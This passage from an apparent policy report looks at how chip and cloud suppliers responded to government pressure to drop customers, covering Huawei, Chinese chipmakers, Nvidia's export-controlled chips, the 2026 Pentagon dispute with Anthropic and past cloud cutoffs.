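Some of this demand existed because of the order. People who couldn't get a new Huawei phone bought another brand, and TSMC made the processors for many of those phones too. The same could happen in AI. If one developer lost its supply of chips, many of its users would move to a rival, which would then need more chips from the same suppliers.

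TSMC would probably have obeyed even in a slump. It depended on American machines, and North American customers provided more than half of its revenue, so defying Washington could have cost it far more than Huawei's business was worth. We therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of strong demand in this case, because both gave TSMC reason to obey.

The refusal hurt Huawei, whose revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but the company still obtained advanced chips later. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon from TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC had stopped selling directly to Huawei. TSMC reported the matter to the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order apparently matched the part. Sophgo denied having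 any business with Huawei, but the US government added Sophgo to the restricted list in January 2025.

### ASML and China

ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to mainland China. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export licence since 2019. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for the better models of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. The US added its own limits the following month.

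China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly tripled between 2022 and 2024.

| Year | China's share of machine sales | Machine sales to China | ASML's total revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion | €21.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion | €27.6 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion | €28.3 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion | €32.7 billion |

The 2024 share comes from Tom's Hardware and the 2025 share from Caixin Global (2026). Caixin Global calls the 33% a share of revenue, but it matches the shares of machine sales that ASML reported each quarter. Sterling (2025) reported for Reuters that China provided 36% of ASML's total revenue in 2024, which includes income from servicing machines.

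China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch licensing rule took effect. The rise came partly from Chinese orders that ASML could not fill in 2022 but could deliver in 2023, when chipmakers elsewhere postponed theirs. Chinese chipmakers also kept buying less advanced machines because they expected more American restrictions, according to TrendForce.

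ASML held licences that let it ship some of the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023. The Dutch government partly revoked one of these licences just before they expired. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for the shipments to stop. ASML complied and said that the change affected only a few customers.

Withholding EUV machines from Chinese customers probably cost ASML very little. Chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung also wanted the machines, which became ASML's largest source of machine revenue in 2025, and Chinese customers spent record amounts on its older models. The controls still slowed Chinese chipmakers, which have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, at greater cost.

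ASML's managers have objected to the export controls for years. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, warned in 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it couldn't buy them. After retiring in 2024, he complained that ideology was driving the dispute more than facts. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, has said that the restrictions are becoming harder to justify on national security grounds. In its annual report for 2024, ASML said that uncertainty over the controls was one reason some customers were spending cautiously. It also announced plans in the report for a repair centre in Beijing, as Feng noted in the *South China Morning Post*.

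In January 2026 ASML expected China's share to fall to about 20% that year, but still forecast higher total revenue, of between €34 billion and €39 billion (ASML, 2026). ASML has underestimated China's share before. In July 2025 it predicted around 25% for that year, and the result was 33%.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Customers billed in China, including Hong Kong, provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2022. Their share halved to 13% in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia's sales to them rose from about $7 billion to $17 billion because its total revenue grew almost fivefold.

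Nvidia achieved this by designing new chips to fit each new rule.

| Date | What the US government did | What Nvidia did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August–October 2022 | Required licences for the A100 and H100 | Sold the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the rule to the A800 and H800 | Designed the H20, with much less computing power |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Stopped shipping it and lobbied for permission |
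| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 | Offered it again, but sold very little |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Began small shipments by July |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Announced the next day that it had stopped licensed shipments to China |

The redesigned chips were legal, but they frustrated officials. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to let China do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. Governments that wanted to restrict an AI developer would have the same problem if they defined the banned chips by technical thresholds. A ban on supplying the developer at all would be harder to avoid by redesigning chips, although the developer could still try to buy through other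 firms.

### What the H20 order cost

The H20 order of April 2025 was a much harsher test for Nvidia than the one TSMC faced. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the order had no end date and that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia got no grace period to sell the stock it had already made. Its finance chief told investors that the chip had no market outside China, according to VectorShift's record of the call.

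Nvidia had shipped or was due to ship $7.1 billion of H20 products that quarter, which would have been about 15% of its revenue. The H20's buyers were therefore roughly as important to Nvidia as one of its largest direct customers was in mid-2026. Nvidia's write-off was $1 billion smaller than it first expected because it could reuse some materials. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's adjusted gross margin would have been 71.3% without the order, instead of 61%.

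The H20 fits the economists' idea of an asset tied to one customer. TSMC could give Huawei's factory capacity to Apple, but Nvidia had designed the H20 around an American rule for Chinese buyers, and nobody else wanted a deliberately weakened chip. Designing it was the most profitable way for Nvidia to comply with one order, but it made the next order more expensive to obey.

Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Its total revenue still rose 6%, to $46.7 billion. The case shows that a supplier will obey a binding order that costs it around 15% of its sales, at least when growth in the rest of its business covers the loss.

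### Lobbying and permission

Nvidia obeyed the orders but campaigned to change the rules. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the plan to require licences for its data centre products worldwide, which the Trump administration later dropped. After the H20 order, Jensen Huang said that American policy assumed China could not make AI chips and that this assumption was "clearly wrong", according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia earnings top expectations despite US export curbs*. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* says the administration reversed the H20 decision after three months.

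Permission to sell the H20 brought Nvidia little revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the next quarter if political problems were resolved, and that it also asked to sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chip. It sold about $50 million of H20 chips because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them.

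Huang then lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales, so lobbying was probably only part of the reason. The US government was to collect 25% through a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China.

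Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Occhino (2026), *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*. No public evidence shows that the gift affected export policy.

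Even with permission, few chips reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, Beijing began to admit H200 chips case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

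### The halt of November 2026

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed data centre chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to October.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interpreted the halt as a decision to accept a multibillion-dollar loss to avoid trouble in Washington. If so, Nvidia went further than the law required, as many American suppliers did after the US government put their Chinese customers on a trade restriction list. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) did quote Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". But the $2.4 billion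 loss was only 2% of the quarter's revenue, and Beijing was already blocking most deliveries, so Nvidia gave up little by halting sales.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer. The forecast alone would be weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August, just before the quarter in which it sold the $2.4 billion. It does show that Nvidia expects to grow without China, since it is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, although an extra week accounts for more than half of that increase.

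The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department issued a rule that may matter much more. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese firms that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been able to rent them in other countries. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to such firms. It takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

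Of these orders, this one most resembles an order to stop supplying OpenAI or Anthropic, because it targets end buyers that rent their chips from cloud companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, Technopolis News reported. That is about 9% to 13% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at the rate implied by its forecast. Kress said that demand for newer chips would make up for the loss. If she is right, the rule will cost Nvidia little, just as losing Huawei cost TSMC little. Nvidia's results for 2027 should show whether demand did make up for the loss.

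### Chips that reached China anyway

Smugglers have sent Nvidia chips to China despite the controls. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive 11 days later. In December he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

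Much of the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of shipping restricted chips to China. Megaspeed runs data centres and bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, but denies diverting any. Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and said he never gave her confidential information. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has asked for letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Nobody has proved in court that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler.

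Nvidia could profit from smuggling without breaking the law on purpose. It earns the same money from a chip that a smuggler later sends to China as from one that stays in Singapore, so it has little commercial reason to investigate a good customer. Huang said what Nvidia believed, but not how hard it had looked. The company has since appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and introduced software to help detect smuggled chips. It made these changes after years of sales under the controls, while Congress was paying close attention.

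### Seagate, a supplier that kept selling

The American hard drive maker Seagate kept supplying Huawei despite the rule that made TSMC stop. Its two main competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei in 2020, but Seagate continued until September 2021 and was Huawei's only source for much of that time. The Commerce Department found that Seagate had sold more than 7.4 million drives without a licence for about $1.1 billion, nearly a tenth of its revenue over the period. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which the department said was more than twice its profit on the sales.

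Seagate had argued that the rule did not cover its drives, which it made outside the United States. TSMC had relied on a similar argument in 2019, when the rule was narrower and the argument was sound. Both suppliers read an unclear rule in the way that let them keep a large customer. The Seagate case also fits the prisoner's dilemma between suppliers, because its competitors' refusal to supply left more business for Seagate.

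Seagate's penalty came 19 months after the sales ended. It was large enough to make the sales unprofitable, but Seagate would still have expected to profit from them if it had thought its chance of being caught was less than about 50%. A government that wanted suppliers to cut off an AI developer would need to specify exactly which products and intermediaries its order covered, and to check compliance within weeks.

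### Obeying the order while fighting the rule

Most of the evidence suggests that suppliers obey a clear order and work to narrow, delay or reverse it. Nvidia fits this pattern best. ASML stopped shipping and complained, but it found plenty of permitted business and had less at stake. TSMC is a weaker example, since it said little in public against the 2020 rule, perhaps because other customers replaced Huawei so quickly. These cases are too few to show whether the cost of an order determines how strongly a supplier resists it. Nvidia's resistance may also reflect Huang's unusually active lobbying and direct access to the president.

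Delays before the orders took effect helped the customers. Huawei apparently increased its purchases during the 120 days before TSMC stopped supplying it, and ASML's deliveries to China surged as the 2023 restrictions approached. If a government gave suppliers months of notice to stop serving a dangerous AI developer, the developer could likewise use that time to buy as many chips as possible. An immediate order avoids this but can leave the supplier with stock it can't sell, as happened with the H20. A government could offer to buy that stock, which would also remove one of the supplier's reasons to lobby against the order.

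The government also changed its orders, although suppliers consistently obeyed them. The H20 ban lasted about three months, and within a year of it the government was licensing a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's importance to investors may make officials more reluctant to restrict it. After Huang resigned in November 2026, Trump pressed for his return. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day the board reinstated him, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. A president who cares about the stock market might hesitate to order Nvidia to drop a customer, especially an American AI developer whose failure could lower the price of other technology shares.

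### Why an American developer would be different

All the customers in these cases were Chinese, and the governments that gave the orders had a great deal of power over the suppliers. Nvidia is American, TSMC and ASML need American technology, and ASML also needs Dutch export licences. None of the suppliers is known to have invested heavily in its Chinese customers or guaranteed their debts, as Amazon and Broadcom have done for Anthropic.

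The legal position would also be different for an American developer. Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence just by notifying a company, as it did with the H20, but that law does not ordinarily cover domestic sales, such as the sale of a chip to a data centre in Texas. To stop such a sale, the government would need another legal power or a new law, and the developer would be much better placed than Huawei to challenge the order in court and find allies in Congress. Suppliers might then wait for a ruling before they acted. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic is closer to this situation, although the government's complaint was not that Anthropic's AI was too dangerous.

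A foreign government would have even more trouble stopping an American developer. The Netherlands could in principle restrict ASML's machines, and Taiwan could restrict TSMC's chips. But both have gone along with American controls partly because they depend on the United States, which in this case would probably press them to let sales continue.

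## Cases in which suppliers were asked to stop without a clear legal duty

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies doing business with the American military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, kept working with Anthropic. Cloud companies have cut off other customers under weaker pressure, but those customers mattered far less to them.

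### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history.

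Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

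Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Departments that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, got six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, this covered much more than the use of Claude. Renting computers to Anthropic and selling it chips are both commercial activities, so Amazon would have had to choose between the military and one of its most important cloud customers.

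The cloud companies risked losing military business. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion between late 2022 and mid-2028, or at most about $1.6 billion a year for all four. By comparison, Anthropic was already spending about $12 billion a year on compute in early 2026. But the contract is only part of what these companies sell to the US government, and an angry administration could have hurt them in other ways, such as through antitrust cases or export licences.

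### A narrower formal order

On March 4 Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The letters excluded Anthropic from supplying certain military systems, either directly or through a contractor. They did not restrict what other companies could sell to Anthropic.

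In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. The cloud companies' lawyers reached a similar conclusion. Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence (Fortune, 2026), and Google and Amazon took the same position on March 6 (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026).

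The suppliers complied with the part of the request that clearly applied to them. *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba 2026) reported on March 10 that Amazon was helping customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud.

These statements mainly reassured customers that they could still buy Claude. Microsoft resells it through products such as GitHub and its office software, Google through Vertex AI, and Amazon through Bedrock (The Decoder, *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*). There is no public sign that any of them stopped renting computers to Anthropic, even in the five days when Hegseth's post was the only order they had. In April, Amazon signed its ten-year contract with Anthropic, which was still fighting the designation in court.

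### The industry's letters

Other suppliers objected through trade associations. On March 4 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, wrote to Hegseth that it was concerned about reports of a supply chain designation "in response to a procurement dispute". The council did not name Anthropic, but it warned that the uncertainty could threaten the military's access to the best products, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026).

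Groups representing Google, Apple and other companies also urged Trump to reconsider, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported. They argued, in a passage published by the trade group TechNet, that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would have "a chilling effect on U.S. innovation" and help China. Four associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, later filed a brief in Anthropic's California lawsuit.

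A company risks little by objecting through an association that includes its competitors, so Nvidia's membership in the council is weak evidence of what it would have done if Hegseth had told it directly to stop selling chips for Anthropic's use.

Microsoft took a bigger risk by going to court under its own name. *Why Microsoft Is Fighting the Pentagon Over Anthropic Ban* (Johnivan, 2026) reports that the company asked a judge to block the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft warned that an immediate ban could disrupt the military's use of AI and force technology companies to rebuild products quickly. It had its own products to protect, since some contain Claude.

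### The companies that did pull back

Some of Anthropic's customers were much quicker to leave than its suppliers. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other AI models. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single provider. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

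Lawyers encouraged this caution. The firm Mayer Brown said the designation technically covered only certain defence contracts, but advised contractors to prepare for questions about their other government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*. Anthropic feared that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue.

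Emerson's theory of power explains the difference fairly well. Lockheed gets most of its revenue from the US government and could replace Claude cheaply, so it had good reason to obey even a doubtful order. Amazon gets a small share of its revenue from the military and had invested heavily in its relationship with Anthropic. The American exporters who dropped Chinese customers that were not on any restricted list also went further than the law required, but in this case the companies that did so were mostly buyers.

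### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review one of them. It challenged the other designation and the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth in California.

In the California case, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, which stopped the government from enforcing the posts and the first designation while the case continued. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

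The government's lawyers gradually abandoned Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. In March they told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but they would not agree to an injunction against the ban. By the summer they had conceded that no statute authorized it.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Her final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

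Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the department or its contractors continuing to use Claude in its systems. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

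Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws to different orders. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The law in the D.C. case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive. It looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case.

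The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. The D.C. majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In California, the government's lawyers kept raising an incident that involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a public health agency. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

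| Measure | What it restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's post of February 27 | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's post of February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked, and the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| First designation, March | Claude in national security systems | Struck down by the California court |
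| Second designation, March | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, including use by contractors | In force, upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

The last row could still change. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News organisations had reported no decision by early December.

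The government has not been consistent. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, replied that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

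### Why the cloud companies stayed

The case is weak evidence that suppliers will keep a large customer when a government wants them to drop it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft hardly had to defy anyone. The only order that would have required them to stop serving Anthropic was a social media post, and the formal letters that followed within a week were much narrower. The companies obeyed the letters where they clearly applied.

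Even without a formal order, the Pentagon could have punished the three cloud companies for ignoring Hegseth's ban by quietly refusing them future contracts, as Lin pointed out. The expected penalty *f* in the bargaining theory formula was therefore small but not zero. The companies presumably judged that the Pentagon needed their clouds too badly to punish all three at once. If Hegseth had singled out one of them, that company might have found the ban harder to ignore.

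Losing Anthropic's rent was probably not the cloud companies' main concern. Computing was scarce in early 2026, so they could have found other tenants for most of the machines. They had more to lose from the rest of the relationship, because they owned stakes in Anthropic, sold its models to their own customers and expected much larger orders from it. A cloud company with none of these ties might have given in more easily, but no such company was in the same position, so the case cannot show how much each tie mattered.

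The suppliers also had no reason to think they were helping anything dangerous. Anthropic had refused to allow certain military uses, partly on safety grounds, and the Pentagon objected to that refusal. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In April, weeks after the designation, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new Mythos model. So *h* in the formula, the harm a supplier thinks it would prevent by refusing, was close to zero. Bargaining theory predicts that suppliers would stay in these conditions, but so does the cruder theory that suppliers never voluntarily give up a big customer, so we can't tell from this case which theory is right.

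Hegseth's ban does show how a government might put pressure on suppliers it has no power to command. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott" because it threatened companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon in order to hurt one that did. A government sincerely worried about a dangerous developer could try the same tactic by telling cloud companies that it would buy nothing from them while they served that developer. After the August ruling, it would need a statute that allowed this. Neither designation law does, because both concern what the government buys.

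The September ruling may make some refusals riskier for a supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If a cloud company switched off a developer's models because it considered them dangerous, and the military relied on those models, the Pentagon might treat the cloud company itself as a risk. No court has considered such a case, but a company that sells to the military would have to weigh that possibility before putting strict safety conditions in its contracts.

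### Customers that cloud companies did cut off

Cloud companies have sometimes dropped customers when no law clearly required it. Four well-known cases involve Amazon or Microsoft.

In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved its website to Amazon's servers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon for an explanation. Amazon removed the site about a day later. It denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material that it had no rights to and that could put people in danger. Lieberman also urged other companies to stop hosting WikiLeaks. Tableau, a software company that had hosted charts about the cables, said it removed them because of his request. Lieberman had no power to order either company to remove the material.

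In January 2021, days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with a little more than a day's notice. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler posed "a very real risk to public safety". Some Amazon employees had publicly called for the cutoff, and Apple and Google had just removed Parler from their app stores.

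Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued, because the contract also let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules and Parler had not denied breaking them. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli news organisations reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians. Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and some investors had asked questions about it. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and, seven weeks after the report, disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It continued to serve the rest of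 the Israeli defence ministry.

Microsoft did not look at the unit's stored data, so it relied on journalists' reporting and its own business records. A cloud company that had to judge a developer's unreleased model would have even less information. The cutoff may also have had little effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

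In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. It was unclear whether the sanctions required Microsoft to stop serving Nayara, but Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services a few days later. Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, so it may have had good reason to fear EU penalties at first. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and asked a court in Delhi to intervene. Microsoft restored the services about two days after news of the lawsuit, before the court had ruled.

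The table compares these customers with Anthropic. Only Parler's bill is known even approximately, from press reports.

| Customer | Supplier | Main pressure | Importance to the supplier | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon | A senator's inquiry, public anger | Negligible | Cut off in about a day |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | Public and employee anger after violence | About $300,000 a month, or 0.001% of revenue | Cut off with about a day's notice |
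| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Press reports, employees, investors | Probably a few million dollars a year for storage | Lost some services after seven weeks |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions of unclear reach | Probably very small | Lost its services for about a week |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Threat to military contracts | About $3 billion in one quarter, across all suppliers | Kept |

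The estimate for Unit 8200 assumes the unit stored most of the 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data that The Guardian said Microsoft was holding. At a list price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, that much storage would cost roughly $2.8 million a year.

The suppliers dropped the small customers and kept the large one, as bargaining theory would predict. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about 3,000 times what Parler paid in a year. But five cases are too few to show that size was the reason. Amazon and Microsoft owned no part of the four smaller customers, and all of those customers except Nayara had done things that many people found shocking. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a cloud company that quietly ignores a request to drop a small customer seldom makes the news.

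Larger customers can also negotiate away a supplier's right to cut them off. Israel's government has a separate cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. According to The Guardian and its partners, the contract forbids the two companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. If that is accurate, Google and Amazon could not lawfully have done what Microsoft did. A frontier developer that commits to spend a hundred times as much could presumably demand similar protection, although the public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts don't show whether either has it.

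### Requests on safety grounds

There is no well-known case, in 2026 or earlier, of a government or campaign group asking a supplier to stop serving a frontier developer because the developer's AI was dangerous. Someone may have made such a request privately, and a supplier that refused would have little reason to disclose it. The closest case is Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back its computers if a customer's AI harmed humanity. But this was a right the supplier claimed for itself, and SpaceX has not used it.

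Parler is probably the best precedent for a refusal on safety grounds, since Amazon cited danger to the public and acted without an order. But Amazon had been complaining to Parler for weeks and suspended it only after people had died at the Capitol. A warning about an AI model would ideally come before any disaster, when the evidence might be test results that the developer disputed.

The Unit 8200 case suggests how such a request might unfold. Outsiders would publish evidence, employees would protest, and the supplier would hire lawyers to investigate. Some weeks later, it might switch off part of the service. The customer in that case probably paid Microsoft a few million dollars a year, whereas OpenAI brings it about $10 billion a quarter.
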